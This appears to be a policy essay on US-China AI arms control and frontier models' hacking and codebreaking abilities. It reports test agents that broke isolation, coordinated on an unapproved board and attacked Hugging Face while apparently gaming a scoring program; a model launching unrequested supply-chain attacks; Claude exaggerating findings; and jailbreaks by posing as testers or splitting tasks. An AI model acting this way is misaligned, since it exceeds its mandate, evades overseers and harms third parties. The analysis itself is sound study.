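Limits on hacking nuclear command systems would have to forbid any entry, not just damage. A government that finds an intruder can't tell whether the intruder is reading messages or preparing to block a launch order, and it may have to decide which is more likely during a crisis. A ban on entry avoids arguments about intentions, but only the system's owner can check compliance, and only if it notices the intruder. The two sides would also have to agree on a list of protected systems, which is difficult because some satellites and radio links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and publishing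 the list would show hackers which systems to target.

### Reporting incidents

Notifying each other of AI incidents would require less of each side. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. He said each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would also need to agree on a threshold for passing reports to each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to involve serious physical or economic harm, as when an accidental attack shuts down a hospital.

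The United States and the Soviet Union made a very similar agreement in 1971. Each promised to tell the other at once about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. The comparison holds only for accidents, since the side at fault wants the other to believe it was an accident. No government will report a deliberate attack, and a government could also use the channel to pass one off as an accident.

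The receiving side could check a notice against its own network records, but it would learn that a notice was missing only if it found the intrusion itself. A useful notice might have to describe the flaw that the agent used, and the other side could exploit that flaw elsewhere. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information. Each side also has to answer when the other calls. When the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the call.

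### Testing each other's models

"Shared testing" could mean swapping methods or test questions, or letting the other side test a model. Bessent has proposed only an exchange of good practice. That would reveal little, although the other side would still learn something about which attacks work from a good description of how to measure hacking skill.

Either government can test the other country's open-weight models without permission, and American officials have already tested several Chinese ones. Closed models are harder to test because the host controls access and could present a weaker version under the same name. The host could hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could then check that the model running in a data centre was the one that passed the test, but only with access to the data centre. Such checks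 will become more necessary, but also less likely to happen, if more Chinese companies follow Alibaba in keeping their weights private.

### Capping training

Of these proposals, only a cap on training would limit how capable models become. It is also the easiest to check from a distance, because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. If the cap were set at the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, 30,000 of these chips would take about three months to reach it, and a thousand in a basement would take about eight years.

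Satellite images can reveal data centres of that size by their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and few factories can make the chips. But the images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, suggested in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they are processing. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already visit private factories that make legitimate products, and the rules let owners protect trade secrets. That is a fair precedent for inspecting large data centres, though not for finding hidden ones.

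A cap would get weaker over time because better methods produce the same skill with fewer operations, and a developer can distil an existing model for much less than it cost to train. A cap would also not affect models that already exist. A limit that officials never lowered might therefore slow the leading labs for a while without preventing anyone from gaining Mythos-level hacking ability.

American chip controls make a cap even harder to verify. Bessent says China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply. He thinks it is many years behind. If China succeeds, outsiders will find Chinese chips much harder to count. A government that may one day want to verify a cap has some reason to prefer that its rival buys chips whose serial numbers it knows.

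### What happens when the other side cheats

States have a poor record of keeping promises about hacking. In 2015 UN experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed that states should not knowingly damage each other's critical infrastructure. That December hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Also in 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security firms saw fewer such thefts for a time, though the decline had started earlier, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. In 2024 they said Chinese state hackers had broken into American energy and water systems and were ready to disrupt them, which China denied.

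A secret violation of a cap would be worse, because the honest side would have given up its lead. The closest precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme in laboratories that looked much like civilian ones. The precedent fits a promise not to use a model in some way, since that use could also be hidden. It fits a cap on training less well, because a large training run needs about as much electricity as a power station produces, which makes it harder to hide than a laboratory.

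Supporters can reply that the broken promises had neither inspectors nor an agreed penalty, so they are weak evidence about an agreement that had both. The more persuasive reply is that a rival's cheating does much more harm under some agreements than others. A country that spares hospitals while its rival attacks them has lost almost nothing of military value, and it can still retaliate against other targets. A country that reports its accidents to a rival that hides its own is probably still safer than before. But a country that keeps to a training cap while its rival exceeds it could lose its lead, so it makes sense to demand inspections for a cap and to accept much weaker checks on promises to spare hospitals or report accidents.

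Apart from the risk of cheating, the two sides also have different interests in a cap. China is some months behind, so a cap at today's level would favour the United States, and Beijing would probably want chips in return. But Washington has been tightening its chip controls, and The Straits Times reports that Bessent regards the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel on the September summit that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

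Talks between the two armed forces suggest he is right about the pace. They have discussed unsafe encounters at sea under a formal agreement since 1998, and in November officials met in Washington on crisis communication and in Shanghai on maritime safety. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing revealed after the September summit, was still unfinished, partly because of disagreement within the American administration.

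## How much offensive cyber power the models have shown

Each of the four positions depends partly on how much the strongest models add to what skilled hackers can already do. There is hardly any reason to license models that add little, let alone guard them as closely as warheads. But a government has good reason to care who holds the weights of a model that can break into a well-defended network on its own.

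Most published figures come from the companies that make the models. The companies have mixed incentives, because a frightening test result attracts regulators but also advertises the product. The best outside check is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, often before release.

Anthropic's own figures show a sharp jump in offensive ability within two months. Its researchers gave two models flaws in the Firefox browser and asked them to write working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. But the test left out the browser's sandbox, which stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a user's machine. Anthropic also says Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system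 known for its security, during a search that cost less than $20,000. The flaw lets an attacker crash a computer but not control it.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

To test whether models could carry out a whole attack, the AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the entire network. Many steps depend on earlier ones. For example, a password from one machine may open the next. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, though its researchers estimated 14 in an earlier paper.

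The model works alone, with a fixed allowance of tokens (words or parts of words) to read and write. Opus 4.6 completed about 10 steps on average with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. An attacker could get that improvement by paying for more tokens, without knowing any more about hacking.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It finished three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two of ten runs a few weeks later, and in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six. Ten runs are too few to show that the first Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5, because a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent could plausibly finish three out of ten. But the results suggest that two companies reached a similar level within weeks of each other.

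The institute has a shorter simulation, called Cooling Tower, of an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, and the newer version completed it in three of ten runs.

Neither simulation includes defenders or the monitoring software that many companies run, and neither penalizes a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks after someone had given it access. Just Security quotes the institute as calling the model a "step up" from other frontier models, which is much milder than the Pentagon's talk of revolutionary warfare.

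The lack of defenders in the tests also makes a success rate of 30 percent hard to interpret. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed has an 83 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts. If the first failure alerts the defenders and they lock the attacker out, the chance stays at 30 percent.

### Longer tasks and newer models

The institute also measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks models can complete. Its researchers estimate how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, but by February 2026 they had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability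 advancing?* (May 2026), the institute reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of even the faster trend.

This is good evidence of rapid progress, but the tasks are narrow problems with a clear right answer. Few are long enough to challenge the newest models, so the estimates for those models are the least certain. The institute kept the token allowance low to compare old and new models fairly, so the results probably understate what the newest ones can do. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, warned that such skills would be broadly available within months. CyberScoop notes that their statement didn't specifically cite secret evidence.

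The institute later tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that the victim will later install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assignment. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). These percentages depend on a model's inclination to attack unasked as well as its ability, so Astra might well succeed more often if told to attack. The unrequested attacks are also a reason not to treat Astra as an ordinary weapon, because an army has limited use for a weapon that attacks targets it wasn't assigned.

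### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. Under the framework's 2025 edition, a model can qualify by finding zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and writing working exploits for them without human help. It can also qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. The level below, "High", covers models that make attacks much easier to scale up, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets.

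OpenAI first treated a new model as High in February 2026, as a precaution, and the move from High to Critical took about seven months. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, which gives the company a reason not to use the label lightly.

The Critical level describes what a model can do without its safeguards. It is a poor guide to what customers can do, since the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests and OpenAI reserves the full capabilities for a small group of testers. It also doesn't measure harm. A model could qualify by breaking into well-protected systems in a laboratory, even if nobody knew what an enemy could achieve with that access.

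OpenAI decides whether its own models reach the level, so a government that used the level as its threshold for export licences would be letting the company decide which of its products needed one. The threshold would also be hard to apply to OpenAI's competitors, who run different tests and use different labels.

### Intrusions into real systems

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations. It blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic, the hackers told the model it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made only four to six important decisions in each campaign.

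According to Just Security, the hackers used relatively unsophisticated tools against about 30 targets and broke into only a handful. Anthropic said the targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It also admitted that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

The model mainly saved the group labour, since the hackers could have done the same with more staff. That still helps a spy agency, which is always short of skilled people. Anthropic is the only source for most of the details, and outside researchers complained that it had published none of the technical traces needed to check them. The campaign is also a poor guide to current risks because the hackers used models much weaker than Mythos Preview.

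In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and reported on August 26 that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

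This is stronger evidence than the institute's simulations because Hugging Face is a real company with its own security staff. The agents also got in without a human hacker directing them. But Hugging Face lets outsiders upload files and run programs, so it is probably more exposed than a bank or a military network. OpenAI's computers were also running hundreds of agents at once, and a thief with a copy of the weights would have to pay for that computing. The intrusion supports the fear that developers can't control their models more than it supports the idea that the models are weapons. It also happened inside a company that was trying to measure this danger, which should worry anyone who wants to leave testing to the developers.

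### The tests on classified systems

Senator Mark Warner has made the most dramatic public claim about military networks so far, that Anthropic's newest model got through classified systems within hours in NSA tests. The New York Times reported that these tests were controlled, according to Dnes.bg.

A controlled test could still be alarming. The NSA knows a great deal about protecting networks, and if a model found serious flaws that the agency had missed, a rival's model might find them too. But the public doesn't know how the test worked. Most classified networks have no direct connection to the internet, so the testers may have started the model inside, with access that a foreign spy would first have to gain. Nobody has said whether defenders were watching, how serious the flaws were, or how long human testers would have needed to find them. Without that last figure, it is hard to judge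 how impressive "within hours" is, since experienced testers sometimes find a way into a large organisation on their first day.

The claim is therefore weak evidence that models should be treated as strategic weapons, though it is a good reason to let the NSA use them on its own networks.

### AI and encryption

A new way to break encryption could be worth more to an intelligence service than many software flaws. A patch can fix a flawed program, but a weakness in an encryption method affects every program that uses it, and replacing the method takes years. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption, and no upgrade protects messages they have already recorded.

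Websites and messaging apps mostly rely for security on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, a widely used method, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers multiplied to get a very large number, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem. A large enough quantum computer, which calculates using the physics of tiny particles, could solve both, but today's publicly known quantum computers are far too small.

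In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published cryptographic methods meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM sets up a shared secret key between two computers, and ML-DSA signs documents and software. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

Anthropic's models have found weaknesses in encryption methods, but none in the forms now in use. In July 2026, Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of the common AES cipher, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). On November 30 Anthropic published four papers based on work by unreleased models. One contains a quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

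The algorithm is faster than earlier attacks only on very large lattices, but there it is much faster. Earlier attacks take a number of operations that grows roughly like 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the blocks that make up the lattice, so doubling n squares the work. In the new attack, for a fixed number of blocks, the work grows roughly like n raised to the power of log n. In a simplified version of that formula, going from n = 256 to n = 512 increases the work from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2⁸¹, while 2ⁿ goes from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

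The simplified formula leaves out large factors in the exponent that make the attack hopeless at the sizes people use. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), independent cryptographers estimate that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. By comparison, trying every 128-bit AES key takes 2¹²⁸ operations, which is already out of reach. The stronger versions of the standards also use more blocks but keep n at 256, so users wouldn't run into the growth in n that favours the attack.

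The reviewers expect someone to improve the attack soon, but don't know whether any improvement will threaten real systems. Anthropic found no better attack on either standard using ordinary computers. Its other three papers increased confidence in a slower kind of lattice encryption. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, said such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist yet, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

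OpenAI's mathematics has also led to new attacks on structured lattices, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group. These attacks need only an ordinary computer and rely on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. They run in only slightly less than exponential time, and the group still considers the best known attacks on the two standards far beyond practical reach. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that OpenAI's release of more than 300 results in October had already worried leading cryptographers. The two companies' results show that AI can now contribute to original research on codebreaking, which is more surprising than its ability to find bugs in old programs.

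### The statements of December 2

Two days after Anthropic's papers came out, the NSA warned of a "significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information. It cited both recent discoveries by AI companies and the existing worry about quantum computers, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. The same day, the NSA, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said jointly that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

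The two statements can both be true, although they sound contradictory. A discovery may be dangerous over ten years but not this week. The joint statement's wording also leaves room for an immediate but narrow threat, for example to one old method or to a target valuable enough to justify enormous expense. The two statements had somewhat different audiences. The NSA wrote mainly for operators of military and intelligence networks, who may need to keep a secret for decades, while the joint statement also had to reassure ordinary bank customers.

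Officials have confirmed that more than one American AI company disclosed discoveries that affect encryption now in use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that an American official told The Wall Street Journal the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published that week, but would not name the companies. In Britain, Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's technology chief, confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use but said people shouldn't worry about their bank accounts, according to Smout, in *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

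Nobody has disclosed which algorithm is affected, by how much, or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". In The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*, he advises people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is vulnerable. However, Techkoll's *NSA bad Open AI och Anthropic pausa kryptografiforskning, enligt New York Times* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that nobody had cracked RSA-2048, the most common size of RSA key.

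The NSA's guidance is weaker evidence about the discovery than it seems. It tells operators to remove several unapproved methods and suggests larger RSA keys of 3,072 bits where an upgrade has to wait. The agency would be unlikely to suggest RSA at all if someone could break it outright, so the discovery may only have reduced the safety margin. But the NSA had preferred keys of that size for years, and Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe any of the listed methods as broken.

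Outside experts mostly advised acting quickly without panicking. Experts quoted in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move to the new methods quickly. Filippo Valsorda, a developer who works on cryptography, told The Wall Street Journal that the NSA's statement was "not business as usual". The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, objected to how Anthropic had handled its own announcement. He asked why it was left to people like him to say publicly that the result didn't affect cryptocurrencies, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Vague warnings can also do damage. Bitcoin fell nearly 14 percent on December 3, according to CNA's *Why the race is on to protect encryption*.

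The discovery seems real and is probably important, but only a small group can judge its size. Late on December 2, a group of technology companies that included Google, Apple and Microsoft issued its own call for a faster switch to post-quantum methods, which competitors rarely do together without good reason. The NSA was already urging the same upgrade before the discovery, so its warning alone doesn't show how much the AI results changed its view. House Democrats had already asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic and OpenAI on November 30, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

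The government may also have begun to treat some of this research as nearly secret. Techkoll relays a New York Times report, based on anonymous sources, that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and restrict it to a small team working closely with the agency. Separately, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break encryption. If both reports are right, the companies are limiting one use of their models, which interferes with ordinary customers much less than restricting the models themselves would.

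Encryption gives the best support so far for calling a model a strategic asset. A state that alone knew how to break a common encryption method could read its rivals' messages for years. But the advantage would come from the attack technique, which might fit in a few pages, and a spy who stole those pages wouldn't need the model. The model's weights would matter mainly to someone who wanted to find the next attack. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that AI companies need to protect their models like "the national security assets they've become". His advice is reasonable, but a company that guards its weights would still be exposed if it left its researchers' unpublished results on an ordinary office network.

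The agencies also said in their joint statement that they expect criminals and foreign adversaries to have similar capabilities eventually, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). This is a reason to replace the encryption quickly rather than rely on secrecy.

### From a break-in to a military effect

Public tests of AI models cover the early part of a military cyberattack fairly well and the rest hardly at all. To black out a port on the night of a landing, for example, hackers have to find a flaw in the power company's software, reach the right network, understand the equipment, stay hidden until the chosen hour and then cause damage that lasts long enough to matter.

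Access is often the first obstacle, because many military and some industrial networks are not connected to the internet. The computer worm Stuxnet, which researchers generally attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It probably entered the plant on a USB drive. A model like Mythos might have found the worm's four zero-days more cheaply, but someone would still have had to get the worm into the plant.

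Stuxnet's makers also needed to know which controllers the plant used and how its centrifuges were arranged. Models may help a great deal to analyze such details, since they can read thousands of stolen manuals and network diagrams faster than any team of analysts. But spies still have to steal the documents, and some of the most useful knowledge, such as how operators react to a strange gauge reading, may never have been written down.

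Hackers may have to wait undetected after breaking into a network, but none of the public tests requires a model to go unnoticed for months. American agencies said in 2024 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American networks for at least five years. It mostly relied on stolen accounts and the networks' own administrative tools, which attract less attention than malicious programs. Finding more zero-days would help such a group enter new networks, but does less to keep it hidden in those it has already entered. A defender can also cut off access by accident, for example by replacing an old server.

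Poor timing can spoil an otherwise successful operation. The hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in December 2015 had spent at least six months preparing, but the power companies restored service within about six hours. Russian hackers timed their attack on the satellite company Viasat better, disabling tens of thousands of modems about an hour before the invasion of February 2022. But Ukrainian forces had other ways to communicate, and the invasion did not go noticeably better for Russia.

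The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers have to trade off speed, intensity of damage and control over the effects. If they hurry, for example, they have less time to study the target and are more likely to fail or hit the wrong systems. AI could ease this trade-off by doing careful preparation faster. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that models have so far gained more in speed than in control.

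The success rates in the institute's simulations are also more useful to some attackers than to others. A criminal gang can use a model against a thousand weakly defended companies and profit even if most of the attacks fail. An officer planning an air raid needs a particular radar to fail at a particular minute, and can't rely on a 30 percent chance. So the public evidence gives more reason to worry about crime and espionage than about a decisive military weapon. The NSA and its foreign counterparts may know more, since they could test models against copies of real military equipment, but they haven't published any such results.

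## Whether a government can keep the capability from its rivals

A government gains little by classing a model as a strategic asset if its rivals can have the same ability within months. A rival can train its own model, download a published one, or train a cheaper model on a better one's answers. It can also steal the weights, spy on the developers, or buy access under a false name. Guards and licences can hinder theft and access under false names, but they don't stop a Chinese company from training a good model and putting it on the internet. The value of a control therefore depends largely on how long such a company takes to catch up.

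### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually express the lag in months. They take an open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to a general index of ability. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched an OpenAI model that was 3.4 months older. But it scored 51 points when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag can therefore be only a few months even when the gap in scores is large, if closed models have just improved sharply.

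The research institute Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January 2026. An earlier estimate was three months. On Epoch AI's index, which puts the results of many tests on one scale, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored about 152 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. These estimates are rough. The plausible range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

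The fullest comparison of open-weight and closed models at hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest usually take an expert with ten years' experience. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind overall, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

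The institute trusts the simulations less, because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long task. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests, although DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few tasks and the testers had to ask again.

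The figure can't be used to predict when an open model will match Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before that jump. In June Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, said open models could soon have similar cyber abilities (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Later tests suggest this is taking a little longer. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine and measured how far each got towards a working exploit. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models, The Decoder reports. On October 16, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. That would put GLM-5.3 level with the leading models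 of mid-March to mid-April, so at best it had just reached Mythos Preview's initial level.

All of these figures concern published models, so they are a better guide to what criminals can use than to what the Chinese state can. Chinese companies have begun to weaken the hacking skills of the versions they publish, or to keep their models' weights private. If more of them do this, the measured lag will grow even if China's intelligence services fall no further behind, since those services may have access to stronger versions that outsiders never test.

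### What a delay of four to seven months buys

Withholding a model generally delays rivals only until the control ends or they catch up, whichever comes first, and theft can shorten the delay further. If the United States withholds a new model from foreigners for a year, and a Chinese company publishes an equivalent after four to seven months, the control delays rivals by only those four to seven months. For the rest of the year, it mostly burdens the allies and customers who obey it.

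Defenders who have the model could do a lot in that time. According to Verizon, organisations take about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers are known to use. If they kept halving the remainder at that pace, about 22 percent of the flaws would still be open after four months and 7 percent after seven. But the 55 days are counted from when a patch exists. If finding the flaws and writing the patches takes the first two months, the shares rise to about 46 and 15 percent. The real shares would probably be higher, because the systems left until last tend to be the hardest to fix. Four months is enough for a browser maker to repair its product and for most people's computers to install the update, but hardly enough for a town to replace its pump controllers.

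A delay also gives the leading country's spies a standing advantage. The institute estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks a model can handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a country with a lead of four to seven months would have a model that can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its rival's can. An intelligence service would want that advantage, though it is much smaller than the decisive lead Aschenbrenner had in mind.

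Open weights can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far. Even if it did, it could only stop American releases.

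### Stealing the model or the recipe

A rival that steals the weights doesn't have to wait. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. A company can make this much harder by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take three months, which gives the company more time to notice, but the limit wouldn't stop an employee who can plug in a drive and copy the weights directly.

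Stolen weights also become outdated quickly, so a thief who gets one model has to steal the next or fall behind again. Knowledge of how a company trains its models may be worth more in the long run, because a rival can use it to build later models itself. A spy can also memorize the most important points.

American prosecutors have described very simple methods of stealing such knowledge. In March 2024 they charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies. SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024) reports that he allegedly copied company files into a notes app, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A colleague allegedly scanned his badge to make it look as if he was in the office when he was in China. If this is accurate, one of the world's best-defended technology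 companies failed to notice the theft for a long time.

The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on October 9, 2026. According to the criminal complaint, a colleague found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that Alfozan allegedly went back for it on October 5 and that one of his bags contained a similar device. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted and is presumed innocent, as Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* notes.

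Alfozan is charged with intercepting conversations, and the published allegations don't mention a foreign government. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the incident showed how far people would go to supplant American leadership or at least keep up with it, according to Frudd's article on foreign espionage in The Epoch Times. Because Alfozan is a Saudi national, the case may strengthen calls to keep foreign engineers away from the best models. Searching the conference rooms regularly would be cheaper and would also catch spies who are American.

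### Access through somebody else's account

A small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported that they belonged to a private Discord channel and that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says they used that person's credentials and information from a data leak at another company, then had the model build simple websites. Bloomberg's source said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models too. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating and had found no sign that the group got beyond the contractor's systems. The Insider's *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели* reports that Raluca Saceanu, who heads a cybersecurity company, said it was probably a misuse of access rather than a classic hack.

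Nobody appears to have been hurt, and the weights were not taken. But if hobbyists could get in on the first day, a foreign intelligence service that bribes or blackmails a contractor probably could too, and it would be less likely to disclose its access.

Most foreign users don't need such tricks to reach the ordinary commercial models. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage from Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of Claude, which describes a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The cell used several copies of Claude as software engineers, one to write guidance code, another to do research and another to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the users got round others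 by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work between sessions. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

Frudd writes that, according to the same report, the Iranian regime used Anthropic's models to track and target US Navy ships. He adds that a China-linked operation used Claude to find Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and try to recruit them as spies. Trevithick (2026) also links the report to Russia in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*. These claims all rest on Anthropic's own reading of its users' accounts, and the company has to guess who is behind them. It is also hard to say how much Claude helped. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that putting a rocket's guidance on a phone-class computer is a project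 for second-year students.

The users in these military cases wanted a programmer or an analyst. None of them needed the model to break into anything, so a licence rule that covered only models with exceptional hacking skill could have missed them. But Anthropic could see what they were doing and refuse some of it, because they were using its computers. If the cell in Yemen had downloaded an open-weight model, probably nobody outside the cell would have known.

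A foreign company with enough accounts can also distil a model by training its own on millions of the model's answers, but this copies only what the answers contain. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at exploits than the American models. That would make sense if the American companies' filters blocked requests for exploits, leaving few good answers to copy. If so, filters meant to stop criminals also slow down imitators, at least for this skill.

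### Controlling the chips instead

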